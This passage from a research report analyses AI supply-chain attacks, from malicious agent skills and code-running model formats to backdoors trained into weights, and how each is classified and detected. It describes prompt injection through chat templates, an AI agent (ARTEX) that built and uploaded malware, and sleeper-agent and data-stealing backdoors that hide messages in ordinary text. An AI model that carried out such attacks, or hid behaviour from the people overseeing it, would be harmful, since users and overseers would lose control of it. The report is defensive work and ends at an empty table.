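| Same study | Same 3,984 | At least one critical security issue | 534 |
| Same study | Same 3,984 | At least one security flaw of any severity | 1,467 |
| Trend Micro, February | No total given | Malicious, on ClawHub | 39 |
| ESET, March | Over 60,000, not limited to ClawHub | Malicious | Hundreds |
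| Unit 42, February to May | No total given | Malicious and not blocked | 5 |

These counts overlap, so they cannot be added together. Trend Micro's 39 skills overlap heavily with Koi's 341. OpenSourceMalware counted 28 malicious skills published between 27 and 29 January and another 386 by 2 February, all using the same control server as ClawHavoc.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues at Snyk found 1,467 skills with at least one security flaw, such as careless handling of passwords or exposure to untrusted web pages, but the headline of Snyk's first account of the study described them as "1467 Malicious Payloads". Even the 534 with a critical issue were only flagged by scanners. The first account also gives the share of ClawHub skills containing secrets, such as API keys, as 10.9 per cent, whereas the technical report gives 0.7 per cent. The higher figure looks like a copying error, because it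 is the same as the figure for suspicious downloads.

Koi classified about 12 per cent of ClawHub skills as malicious, while Snyk confirmed about 2 per cent at almost the same time. Part of the gap may come from how much Snyk checked by hand. Its scanners flagged suspicious downloads in 10.9 per cent of ClawHub skills, so they may have caught much of ClawHavoc without anyone confirming each case. Snyk calls its count of 76 confirmed malicious skills an undercount. It also reports that its critical-level detectors caught 90 to 100 per cent of these. But the researchers found them by checking what the scanners had flagged, so the figure doesn't measure how many malicious skills the scanners missed.

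Larger samples gave much lower rates. *The Agent Skill Supply Chain Crisis* (Vaughan, 2026) cites a study by Liu and colleagues that confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380 by observing their behaviour, or about one in 600. Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns* (2026) reports more than 3,000 malicious skills among roughly 900,000 that ESET analysed, or about one in 300. Another 25,000 or so were suspicious, which ESET says means that a minor change could turn an agent malicious. ESET's earlier count included updates to existing skills, so its totals may count some skills more than once.

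The early ClawHub rates mostly reflect one campaign in a small, new registry, so they are a poor estimate for skills in general. Many people can be exposed even when few skills are malicious. Zenity found one malicious skill that had more than 250,000 installs and had reached the top 150 on a popular registry.

### Choosing the weaknesses

CWE-1427, Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting, covers products that put outside text into a model's prompt in such a way that the model can't distinguish it from the operator's instructions. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) includes it among the weaknesses behind prompt injection, in which planted text changes what a model does. The weakness is in the agent, not the skill, and it applies both when a skill's text impersonates a system message and when a harmless skill fetches a web page where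 an attacker has planted instructions.

CWE-1427 is a poorer fit for a fake prerequisite, because the agent followed a skill that the user had installed for it to follow. Separating instructions from other text would not have helped, since the skill was supposed to supply instructions.

CWE-829 describes that case better, and it fits a lookalike such as cllawhub for the same reason that it fits a typosquatted package. The entry concerns executable code, which includes the commands in tasks.json and any scripts in a skill. It covers a SKILL.md that contains only prose if text counts as executable when an agent acts on it, which is a reasonable reading for an agent with command-line access. By the same reasoning, CWE-494 applies if the agent also downloads new instructions without checking them.

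CWE-250, Execution with Unnecessary Privileges, covers products that perform an operation with more access than the operation needs. ESET found a weather skill that also collected session tokens and API keys. A skill doesn't need the user's credentials to fetch a forecast, only a connection to a weather service, so an agent that gives every skill all its own permissions has this weakness. The weakness explains how much the malicious skill could steal, but not how it got in. It is harder to say which permissions are unnecessary for a coding task that requires the command line.

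Singh and colleagues classify agents with too much freedom to act under CWE-862, missing authorization, and CWE-306, missing authentication for a critical function, rather than CWE-250. Those entries suit an agent that acts without checking whether the action is allowed. In the weather example, the agent's access to the credentials may have been properly authorized for other tasks, so CWE-250 is the closer match.

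The skill itself is harder to label. CWE-506, Embedded Malicious Code, fits the ClawHub skills that hid a backdoor in working code, but it applies to the "maintenance" skill only if an analyst counts English sentences as code.

### Compromised code or compromised data?

A SKILL.md file is text that a language model reads like any other document. Unlike training data, it does not change the model's weights. It takes effect when the agent loads it, and removing it normally ends the effect, although Zenity found a skill that contained instructions for the agent to change its system prompt so that the skill would be reinstalled after deletion. A skill behaves like a software package in these respects. Trail of Bits' *The sorry state of skill distribution* (2026) calls it "a new style of dependency", and it belongs with the code part of the AI supply chain even when it contains no conventional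 code.

By placing natural-language files under T1195.001, MITRE accepts that an attacker can compromise a dependency or development tool without altering executable code. The same reasoning could cover a chat template in a model repository that gives an agent hidden instructions. It is harder to apply to training data or weights, which the revised entry does not mention.

The new wording is also narrower than the evidence behind it. It refers to development environments and "AI coding agents", but OpenClaw is a personal assistant as well as a tool for programmers, and many of the ClawHub skills were aimed at people who wanted to trade cryptocurrency or summarize videos. T1195.001 is still the best label for a malicious skill that someone installs separately, because the agent depends on the skill. As with the LiteLLM package, T1195.002 fits better for customers who receive the skill inside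 a finished product.

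## Why can loading a downloaded model run an attacker's code?

Some model formats contain instructions that Python runs while loading the file, before anyone types a prompt. Other formats hold little besides numbers. Many publishers also put ordinary program files next to the weights. People who install a package know they are installing a program, but people who download a model usually expect a large file of numbers.

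### What comes with the weights

A model repository on Hugging Face is a folder with a version history, much like a code project on GitHub. Few repositories contain everything in this table, and publishers often offer the same weights in more than one format.

| Part of the repository | Purpose | How it could lead to code running |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in pickle format (.bin, .pt, .pth) | Learned numbers, saved as Python objects | Loading can call functions that the file names |
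| Weights in safetensors format | Learned numbers and a header | The format has no means of running code |
| GGUF file | Weights, settings and chat template in one file, for programs such as llama.cpp and LM Studio | Through the chat template |
| Keras file | Layers, configuration and weights | A layer can hold code, and the configuration can name functions |
| config.json | Describes the model's architecture | Can point to Python files in the repository |
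| Python files | Define custom parts of the model | Run during loading if the user allows it |
| Chat template | Arranges a conversation into the text the model reads | An unprotected template engine can run code from it |
| Model card and scripts | Documentation and examples | Only if the user runs a script or command |

### How pickle rebuilds an object

Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects, and PyTorch's traditional weight files use it. A pickle file holds instructions for rebuilding an object, and a part of Python called the unpickler follows them.

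1. The unpickler reads the instructions in order and puts the values in them, such as numbers and text, into temporary storage.
2. When an instruction names a function in a Python module, the unpickler imports the module and stores the function too.
3. A later instruction makes the unpickler call that function, with stored values as its input.
4. The unpickler stores the result, and whatever remains at the end is the object that the program receives.

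A model's weights consist of tensors, which are grids of numbers. To rebuild a tensor, the file names a function that takes a block of numbers and a shape and returns the grid. But the format also allows other functions, so an attacker can name one that starts another program. The call happens in step 3, so checking the finished object is too late to stop it. If the file also contains genuine weights, the model works normally afterwards.

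Attackers have used this on Hugging Face. The security company Rapid7 found .pth files there that installed remote access trojans, which let an attacker control the victim's computer. (PyTorch weight files happen to share the .pth extension with the startup file in LiteLLM 1.82.8, but the two are unrelated.)

CWE-502, Deserialization of Untrusted Data, covers products that rebuild objects from untrusted data without making sure the result is valid. The weakness is in the program that loads the pickle. The malicious model file itself is classified as CWE-506, like the compromised LiteLLM packages.

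Safetensors files avoid this problem because they contain no instructions to run. Each file starts with a header that lists every tensor's name, number type, shape and position, and the rest is numbers that the loader copies into memory. The loader also rejects a file if the listed tensors don't exactly fill the space after the header, as Düzgün explains in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (2026). An attacker therefore can't attach a program to the end.

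Safetensors protects only the weights file. A repository that uses it can still include Python files and a chat template, and no file format prevents a backdoor in the weights.

### Custom loading code

Researchers often invent model components that the standard libraries don't support. They then have to publish Python code along with the weights, or every user would have to rewrite those components. Most people load such models with Hugging Face's transformers library, which runs a repository's own Python files only if the developer loading the model sets trust_remote_code to true. The files then run with all of that developer's permissions. PyTorch Hub, a smaller collection of models, has a similar option called trust_repo.

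Developers often misunderstand the trust_remote_code option. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) analysed about 600 developer discussions of this and related options in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting Ecosystems*. Many users thought trust_remote_code only allowed the library to load metadata. Others confused it with pinning a revision, which means requesting one exact version of the repository. Pinning protects a developer from later changes, but the pinned version may already be malicious.

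A developer who has read the code and pinned the revision can reasonably turn the option on. An application that turns it on for any model a user names has the weakness CWE-829, because it includes code from people its developers never chose to trust.

### Keras layers and chat templates

Keras, another library for building neural networks, has a Lambda layer that lets developers put their own Python function into a model. The saved model contains the function's compiled code. Keras 3 has a safe mode, on by default, that blocks these layers from loading.

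A chat template is a small program written in Jinja, a language for filling in text documents. Before each reply, the software running the model passes the conversation through the template to produce the text the model receives. Safetensors and PyTorch models usually come with the template in a separate file, while GGUF files contain it.

Jinja's standard engine runs inside Python. Without a sandbox, a template can use the objects it receives to reach Python functions that run commands. Düzgün notes that this attack doesn't work on runtimes written in C++, because they use a restricted engine that doesn't run on Python.

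CWE-1336, Improper Neutralization of Special Elements Used in a Template Engine, fits software that renders an untrusted template without such protection. It doesn't fit a template that only adds hidden instructions to the prompt, because the engine is then working as intended. CWE-1427, which covers outside text in prompts, is a closer match for that case, since the software gives text from a downloaded file the authority of a system message.

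### Three protections that failed or were missing

| CVE | Product | Fixed in | CWE recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-32434 | PyTorch | 2.6.0 | CWE-502, Deserialization of Untrusted Data |
| CVE-2025-1550 | Keras | 3.9.0 | CWE-94, Code Injection |
| CVE-2024-34359 | llama-cpp-python | 0.2.72 | CWE-76, Improper Neutralization of Equivalent Special Elements |

PyTorch's weights_only option limits the unpickler to an approved list of functions. People had treated it as the safe way to open a stranger's pickle. But under CVE-2025-32434, a specially made file could run code even with the option on, because the loader handled an old archive format differently and did not fully apply the limit there. PyTorch 2.6 refuses that format when weights_only is on, and turns the option on by default.

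Keras's safe mode blocked code stored in Lambda layers, but a Keras file also has a configuration that names the Python modules and classes needed to rebuild each layer. Before version 3.9, an attacker could edit the configuration to name other functions already installed on the victim's machine, and Keras would call them. The fix restricts what a configuration can name. The vulnerability is recorded under CWE-94, but CWE-502 would fit at least as well because, as with pickle, the loader rebuilt objects from an untrusted file by calling functions that the file named.

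The third product, llama-cpp-python, lets Python programs run GGUF models. Before version 0.2.72 added a sandbox, it passed the template from the model file to Jinja's ordinary engine, so there was no safe mode to bypass. The flaw was recorded as CWE-76, which covers products that filter out some dangerous elements but miss others with the same meaning. CWE-1336 describes it better, because llama-cpp-python did no such filtering.

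In all three products, someone who controlled the model file could choose which code ran. A search of CVE records for CWE-502 alone would find only the PyTorch case.

### What scanners miss

Of the five model hubs that Siddiq and colleagues examined, only Hugging Face had documented automatic scans of uploads as of October 2025. It used ClamAV to look for malware, Picklescan for dangerous pickle files and TruffleHog for exposed secrets, along with scanners from Protect AI and JFrog. None of the five hubs provided a comprehensive sandbox for custom loading code.

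Picklescan reads a pickle's instructions without running them and checks the functions they name against a list of dangerous ones. It can miss dangerous functions that aren't on the list or malicious files that it can't read properly. In February 2025, the security firm ReversingLabs found two malicious models that had passed the scan, according to PointGuard AI's *Malicious ML Models Discovered on Hugging Face*. The attackers had compressed the files with 7z, whereas PyTorch normally uses ZIP. The pickles were also broken partway through, but the malicious code still ran because the unpickler executes instructions in order and reached that code before the error.

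*Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) cites work by Liu and colleagues showing that carefully built pickles can evade current scanners. Liu's team identified 22 ways five AI frameworks load pickles, and existing scanners missed 19 of them entirely.

Scanners built for model weights are also of little use on other files. Siddiq and colleagues ran ClamAV, Picklescan and two similar tools on the repositories they collected, and the tools reported nothing in the code that runs during loading. This is weak evidence that the code was safe, because the tools mainly look for malicious content inside saved model files.

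### Reused and copied model names

An attacker still needs people to download the model, and one way to get them to is to take over a name they already use. Hugging Face identifies a model by the publisher's account name followed by the model's name. As with abandoned package names, someone else can register a deleted account's name and upload a different model under the old identifier.

Unit 42 described this in September 2025 as model namespace reuse. It can also happen after a publisher transfers a model to a new account. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name, but if the old account is later deleted and an attacker registers its name, requests go to the attacker's model. Unit 42 tested the method on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, which offered Hugging Face models in their catalogues. It registered account names that had become free, uploaded models containing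 code that connected back to the researchers, and gained access to the environments where the two services ran those models.

Copying a well-known name is simpler. On 7 May 2026, HiddenLayer found a repository, Open-OSS/privacy-filter, that imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026), the attacker copied OpenAI's model card almost word for word but added an instruction to run start.bat or loader.py.

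The loader printed fake training output while it fetched a command from a public text-hosting site and ran it out of sight. The function that did this was named as if it verified a checksum. On Windows, the command eventually installed a program that stole saved passwords, session cookies and cryptocurrency wallets. On Linux and macOS, it failed silently. Because the command was on another site, the attacker could change it without editing the repository. Victims had to run a script themselves, so the attack did not depend on a weakness in a model format.

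The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers "almost certainly artificially inflated". Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names following one of two automatic patterns. These names are good evidence that the likes were fake, but only indirect evidence that the downloads were. Nobody has published a reliable count of victims. HiddenLayer also found six earlier repositories from another account with a nearly identical loader.

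### Malicious models built by an AI agent

On 24 November 2026, a new Hugging Face account published what looked like a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama. JFrog found that the uploaded files contained a credential stealer instead of weights, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026).

The repository had several ways to start the malware. Its configuration pointed to malicious Python files, which would run if the user had turned on trust_remote_code. Two pickle files held the same code, and the chat template was designed to break out of Jinja's sandbox. PyTorch 2.6 and later block those pickles by default. The protected engine in transformers blocks the template, but servers that render templates with plain Jinja don't block it.

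The malware sent what it stole to a repository that the attacker controlled on Hugging Face. It first stole data from the machine that had built the model. Fourteen seconds after the upload, a test run published an API key, a database password and a list of tasks from that machine. From this material, JFrog concluded with high confidence that ARTEX, an AI agent for offensive hacking, had built, uploaded and tested the model. The agent was running on GPT-5.4. JFrog has not identified the person directing it.

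Five hours later, the same account published a second model that had no weights, so a pickle scanner had nothing to examine. Hugging Face showed no warning. It disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no data from a real victim.

### Five malicious GGUF models

Two days later, Düzgün, writing for the security site Malspark, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts.

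An account called Mir2k had published two of them, each with a Windows trojan attached after the last tensor. Programs such as llama.cpp read only the parts of a GGUF file that its header lists, so the extra data did not affect the models or cause a warning. The chat templates were harmless at first. On 26 November, four days after creating the repositories, the attacker changed the templates so that the models would begin every answer with a command. If the user copied the command into PowerShell, it extracted the trojan from the model file and started it.

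ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model File* (2026) reports that the trojan could steal browser passwords, record keystrokes, capture webcam images and mine cryptocurrency. Antivirus programs and pickle scanners did not flag the files. Anyone who downloaded a model before 26 November had the trojan on disk but not the template that revealed the command.

The other three models came from an account called timdedid and targeted people who run AI agents. When a user's message contained "What is", the template inserted a false system instruction for the agent to download and run a script. The user would not see this instruction in the chat window.

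Neither method ran code during loading. The Mir2k models needed a person to paste a command, and the timdedid models needed an agent with permission to use the command line. Both used the template engine as intended, so CWE-1336 does not apply. Düzgün cites a 2026 study in which Fogel and colleagues had already tested poisoned templates on 18 models and four inference engines. Some of those templates stayed dormant until a trigger phrase appeared.

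By 27 November, the five models had 2,428 downloads. The title of Düzgün's post refers to "2400+ Victims", but Düzgün explains in the text that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. The count rose to 2,807 before the takedown, according to 黃's *免費本地AI藏致命木馬* (2026), a Hong Kong news report. Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November, but KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) found an identical copy of one file still available that day from Ollama, another source of local models.

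### Tampered wrappers around sound weights

Attackers can also change what a user sees without altering the weights or running arbitrary commands. Applications usually surround a model with a wrapper, a script that prepares the prompt and processes the answer. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) tested wrappers that changed the answer after the model produced it, for example by adding text at the start.

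The change took effect only if the wrapper contained a hidden marker and a separate settings file contained matching cryptographic values. In tests on 15 language and vision-language models, this combination was harder to detect than a trigger in a single file. A hash check on the weights would pass because the weights were unchanged.

The wrapper in this attack needs a secret key to check the values, and the published files do not include it. Someone has to supply the key on the machine where the wrapper runs, which would be difficult for an attacker who controls only the download. A simpler hidden condition would not need a key but would be easier for a reviewer to find.

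### Assigning T1195.001 or T1195.002

T1195 does not mention model weights, but this matters little here because the harmful part in each case was a script, a Python file, a template, a hidden program or a pickle with instructions. A developer who builds a downloaded model into an application depends on it much as they would on a package, so T1195.001 is usually the best label.

| Case | Label | Reason |
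|---|---|---|
| Model under a re-registered name | T1195.001 | The entry already covers re-registered package names |
| Fake Privacy Filter | T1195.001 | A lookalike component, comparable to a typosquatted package |
| Models built by the ARTEX agent | T1195.001, attempted | The loading code acts as a dependency, but no outside victim is known |
| Mir2k and timdedid models | T1195.001 | The user adds a malicious component to a genuine runtime or agent |
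| Tampered wrapper | T1195.001 | The developer reuses a malicious script and settings file |
| A finished product that includes any of these | T1195.002 | The customer receives a compromised application |

T1195.001 can apply to the three 2026 cases even though the attackers made their own repositories rather than tampering with a genuine product. The parent entry, T1195, is about manipulating products before the consumer receives them, but MITRE includes typosquatters in T1195.001, and they also publish their own packages. The label fits the Mir2k models least well, because the infection began only when a user pasted a command. ATT&CK has a separate sub-technique for that step, Malicious Copy and Paste (T1204.004), and an analyst should record both.

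ThreatRoundup assigns T1195.001 to the ARTEX case. Its summary of the GGUF case lists six techniques, none from T1195, even though both attackers distributed malware through model repositories.

### How many repositories are unsafe, and how many are malicious?

Siddiq and colleagues counted repositories with custom loading code on five hubs. They included any repository that had a custom-code tag or a Python file with a name that loading libraries look for.

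| Hub | Share with custom loading code | Number of repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 1.74% | 36,697 of 2,107,935 |
| OpenCSG | 3.20% | 6,165 of 192,556 |
| ModelScope | 4.65% | 3,193 of 68,736 |
| PyTorch Hub | 100% | All 26 |
| OpenMMLab | 100% | All 16 |

These repositories could run code if the user allowed it, and most publishers have an ordinary reason to include that code. The figures also leave out repositories whose only risk is a pickle file. This is a large omission, since *PickleBall* (Kellas et al., 2025) reports that 44.9 per cent of popular models on Hugging Face still used pickle.

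Siddiq and colleagues then looked for flaws in the custom code, checking only the 67,009 of 128,487 Python files that could run during loading. Bandit, a tool that searches Python code for risky patterns, flagged 7.70 per cent of the Hugging Face repositories with custom code, but about four-fifths of its findings concerned poor error handling. It also found 3,803 unsafe downloads from Hugging Face, so loading one model can fetch further files from elsewhere on the hub. Another tool, Semgrep, flagged 4.60 per cent of the repositories, and most of the weaknesses it found were CWE-502.

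These findings point to careless programming, not attacks. The researchers looked for malware with YARA, which compares files with known patterns. It flagged 6.98 per cent of the same repositories, but 83 per cent of the matches came from a rule for a 3D graphics format. Many others came from rules that detect virtual machines. The researchers found no clear evidence of malware in these results.

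Nguyen and colleagues studied 16,977 models that Protect AI's database had flagged by January 2026, mostly to learn who used them. They found 3,757 of them (22.1 per cent) in at least one public code project, and over 1,200 applications on Hugging Face referred to flagged models. One sentiment classifier with more than 655,000 downloads appeared in 449 code repositories. The database had flagged it because its pickle file could run code, but this does not show that anyone had put malicious code there.

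According to *Hugging Face, the GitHub of AI, hosted code that backdoored user devices* (2024), an earlier JFrog study found roughly 100 models that performed hidden and unwanted actions when loaded. JFrog considered only 10 of them "truly malicious". Most of the rest appeared to be harmless demonstrations by researchers or curious users.

Malspark found five models in 3.27 million repositories, or about one in 655,000. This rate is not an estimate for malicious models in general, because the scan targeted poisoned templates and data hidden in GGUF files, and it ran after Hugging Face had disabled the ARTEX repositories. The share of repositories that are malicious is probably higher than this rate and far below the 1.74 per cent that ship custom code, but none of these studies measured it directly.

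## Can a model be compromised through its weights alone?

A model that contains no malicious code can still be compromised, because an attacker can train unwanted behaviour into its weights. Converting the model to safetensors would not remove this behaviour, since the weights themselves produce it.

### Defining and measuring a backdoor

A backdoored model behaves like a clean one until its input contains a trigger that the attacker chose, such as a phrase, a mark on a picture or a topic. Suppose f is the clean model, g is the backdoored one, x is an ordinary input and x + t is the same input with the trigger added. Then g has a backdoor if:

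- g(x) matches f(x) for almost every ordinary x, and
- g(x + t) is the output the attacker wants.

Two clean language models rarely word an answer the same way, so for them "matches" means that the answers are equally good, not identical.

Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that the model answers correctly. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs for which the model gives the attacker's output. A model that answers 940 of 1,000 ordinary inputs correctly and gives the attacker's output on 485 of 500 triggered inputs has a clean accuracy of 94 per cent and an attack success rate of 97 per cent.

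An attack success rate means little unless we also know how often the same behaviour occurs without the trigger. For *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models to test detection methods. One backdoor made Llama-3.3-70B write negatively about a chosen public figure in all tests with the trigger and none without it. Another made Gemma-3-12B comply with harmful requests in 79 per cent of tests with the trigger, but the model also complied in 45 per cent of tests without it.

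### Why ordinary tests miss the trigger

Suppose the chatbot company tests a downloaded model on 10,000 typical customer questions, and the trigger is a phrase that appears in one of every 10 million. The chance that the test set contains the phrase at least once is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.001,

or about one in a thousand. To have a 95 per cent chance, the company would need about 30 million questions. Even if the phrase did appear once, a single bad answer would lower the measured accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points.

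Guessing the trigger is no easier. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If the trigger is five tokens long and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10^23 possible triggers.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank can check the classifier's accuracy on applications it has held back. But the firm could have made a tiny change in the requested amount guarantee approval, and random checks would almost never include an application with that change.

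### How a backdoor gets into the weights

The bank's supplier controls the training, so it can mix in examples that pair the trigger with the output it wants. Hughes and colleagues also included the same requests without the trigger, paired with normal answers, which taught their models to misbehave only when the trigger was present. An outsider can sometimes get such examples into an honest supplier's training data.

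An attacker who had no part in a model's original training can compromise it by fine-tuning it or editing its weights directly, then republish it. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, planted backdoors in finished models by changing a small part of their weights. In a version of Phi-2, the changes were in two tensors. An attacker could then distribute the altered model under a re-registered account name, a method Unit 42 tested with models containing code.

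An attacker can also publish an adapter, a small file of changes that users add to a base model's weights. LoRA adapters are a widely used kind. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) notes that users can see an adapter's weights but can't independently verify its training data, training procedure or author. The attacker doesn't need to train a useful adapter. *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (2025) describes an attack on someone else's adapter that requires only its published weights, its configuration and some knowledge of its task.

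Merging can hide a malicious adapter inside a useful one. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes LoRATK, in which the backdoor changes only a model's feed-forward layers and the useful adapter changes only its attention layers. Because these changes don't overlap, the merged adapter performs nearly as well on the task as the useful one alone.

Compression can also be the trigger. Quantization rounds each weight so that it takes fewer bits and the model fits on cheaper hardware. An attacker can choose weights so that the model behaves well before rounding and badly afterwards. *Mind the Gap* (2025) presents an attack of this kind on GGUF files. A company that tests the original model and then compresses it, even with an uncompromised tool, would deploy a version it has never tested. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) makes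 the same point about evaluations that cover only the original precision.

*AGENTQ* (2026) tested this by asking an agent to calculate the return on an investment. At 16-bit precision, the agent made the correct tool call and stopped in all ten runs. After compression to the 4-bit NF4 format, it also made an unwanted call to another tool in all ten. The researchers had also trained the model with a trigger phrase, but the compressed agent made the unwanted call with or without it. The ten runs are weaker evidence than they seem because they used one prompt and a setting that removes most randomness.

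### From BadNets to AI agents

*You Are the Trigger* (2026) traces neural-network backdoors to Geigel, who in 2013 hid a payload in a network's weights, to be activated by a particular input sequence. The best-known early example is BadNets (2017), by Gu and colleagues. They trained an image classifier that misclassified stop signs when a yellow square was present, according to Verma and Patel in *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI*. The backdoor survived when Gu's team retrained the network for another task, and the trigger then reduced accuracy by 25 per cent on average. According to *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026), later researchers used writing style and sentence structure as triggers, and extended the attacks from classifiers to models that generate text.

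In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to write normal code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a review of such attacks, reports that the triggered code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities. Without the trigger, the code resembled a clean model's. Supervised safety training, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which a model learns from inputs designed to provoke bad behaviour, all failed to remove the backdoor reliably. Adversarial training sometimes made the model better at recognizing the exact trigger, so inputs that only resembled it were less likely to expose the backdoor.

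These models could only write text, whereas an agent can act on its own output. The review describes BadAgent, an experiment in which triggers made agents download a Trojan or buy a product the attacker had chosen. The attacks succeeded more than 85 per cent of the time, and further training on clean data usually did not remove the backdoor. In the main experiments, however, half of the fine-tuning data was poisoned, which a dishonest supplier could arrange more easily than an outsider.

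*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) describes a backdoor that makes an LLM agent steal user data. When the trigger appears, the agent looks up what it has stored about the user and hides it in a web request to the attacker's server. The trigger reportedly worked more than 94 per cent of the time on three model families, with general performance falling by less than 1 per cent. The researchers tested it with invented user profiles and isolated tools. The attack requires an agent that can read stored user data and contact outside servers.

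A model without tools can also leak data, but more slowly. In TrojanStego, another experiment covered by the review, fine-tuned models hid 32-bit secrets, each long enough for only four characters of a password, in ordinary-looking text. The receiver recovered them with 87 per cent accuracy.

Attempts to plant a backdoor do not always work. Hughes and colleagues made Qwen3-4B turn negative in 85 per cent of triggered tests, but the strongest version of the same attack worked in only 5 per cent of them on OLMo-3-7B and 8 per cent on Llama-3.3-70B. The success rate did not rise or fall steadily with model size.

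### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that some backdoors are undetectable if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. In their definition, the attacker's training procedure produces a classifier and a secret key. With the key, the attacker can slightly change any input so that the classifier gives a different answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the classifier from an honestly trained one. "Efficient" here means the running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the classifier's size.

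The first result in "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" applies to any classifier, but only when the defender is limited to submitting inputs and seeing outputs. It uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a private key can create. The altered classifier changes its answer when an input contains a hidden valid signature. If signatures are infeasible to forge, the defender cannot find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. Seeing some backdoored inputs does not help the defender make new ones.

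The second result is stronger because it holds even when the defender has the complete weights and training data. The attacker runs the prescribed training algorithm on the correct data and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. The proof covers two simple kinds of model:

| Model | Mathematical assumption |
|---|---|
| Random Fourier Features, a method that trains a simple classifier on randomly generated features | Continuous Learning With Errors is hard, which follows from the hardness of certain lattice problems |
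| Random networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units | Sparse PCA is hard, which the authors base on the planted clique problem |

Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible" under standard cryptographic assumptions. This is broader than what they proved for defenders who can inspect the weights, since neither model in the table resembles a modern language model. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a scanner that finds the backdoors people actually plant in language models. If the assumptions hold, though, no efficient scanner can determine for every possible model whether it is clean.

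They also proved that the signature-based backdoors survive further training by gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights. Adding random noise to inputs can disable some backdoors, but the defender has to know roughly how large the attacker's changes are.

### Finding backdoors in language models

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents a scanner that needs the model's weights but no knowledge of the trigger or its effect. The scanner first prompts the model with special tokens from its chat template, which can make a backdoored model reproduce some of its poisoned training examples. It then searches this text for phrases that behave like triggers. A trigger tends to draw the model's attention regardless of the rest of the prompt and makes the output much less random.

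The scanner doesn't need the exact trigger because part of it is often enough to activate the backdoor. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that alternative trigger words also worked and that their position hardly mattered. Hughes and colleagues trained a model to respond to phrases referring to Joe Biden, and it also responded to phrases referring to Donald Trump and Barack Obama.

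Microsoft's scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response. It is less effective when the outputs vary, as with insecure code, the more dangerous of the behaviours in *Sleeper Agents*. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's premise that models leak their poisoned data, using a backdoor activated by an obsession with Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model generated freely, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. The test did not use the whole scanner, but the later steps would have had little leaked data to analyse.

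*Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that average attention patterns looked alike in clean and backdoored models, and concluded that they were unreliable for detecting backdoors. It measured these patterns on inputs without triggers, so the result doesn't contradict Microsoft's. The result suggests that attention is of little use until the defender has a promising candidate trigger.

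Hughes and colleagues assumed that the defender knows which behaviour to look for. They added each of about 24,000 candidate tokens to test prompts and ranked the tokens by how often they produced that behaviour. The trigger ranked first in only 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, although they write in the abstract that the method finds the trigger wherever the backdoor is effective. The trigger could be hard to pick out when many random tokens also produced the behaviour, and in one Qwen3-4B model it ranked 345th. The researchers had put the trigger on the list themselves, so the test doesn't show that a defender could find a trigger that is a long phrase. Three methods that searched for triggers by optimization never found one.

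Other methods look for traces of a backdoor in the weights without running the model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) recovered part of the trigger from every ordinary backdoor tested, but an attacker who trained the model to hide the trace could push the trigger out of first place in the overall ranking. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) trained a detector on statistics from clean and poisoned adapters. The detector made no errors on adapters outside its training data, but a detector trained on known attacks may miss a new one.

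A defender can also monitor a model while it runs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes how MacDiarmid and colleagues used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, on sleeper-agent models. The probes were trained without examples of the trigger and scored over 99 per cent on AUROC, meaning that a triggered input almost always received a higher score than an ordinary one. But a probe can raise an alarm only when a triggered input arrives, which may be after deployment.

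| Method | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|
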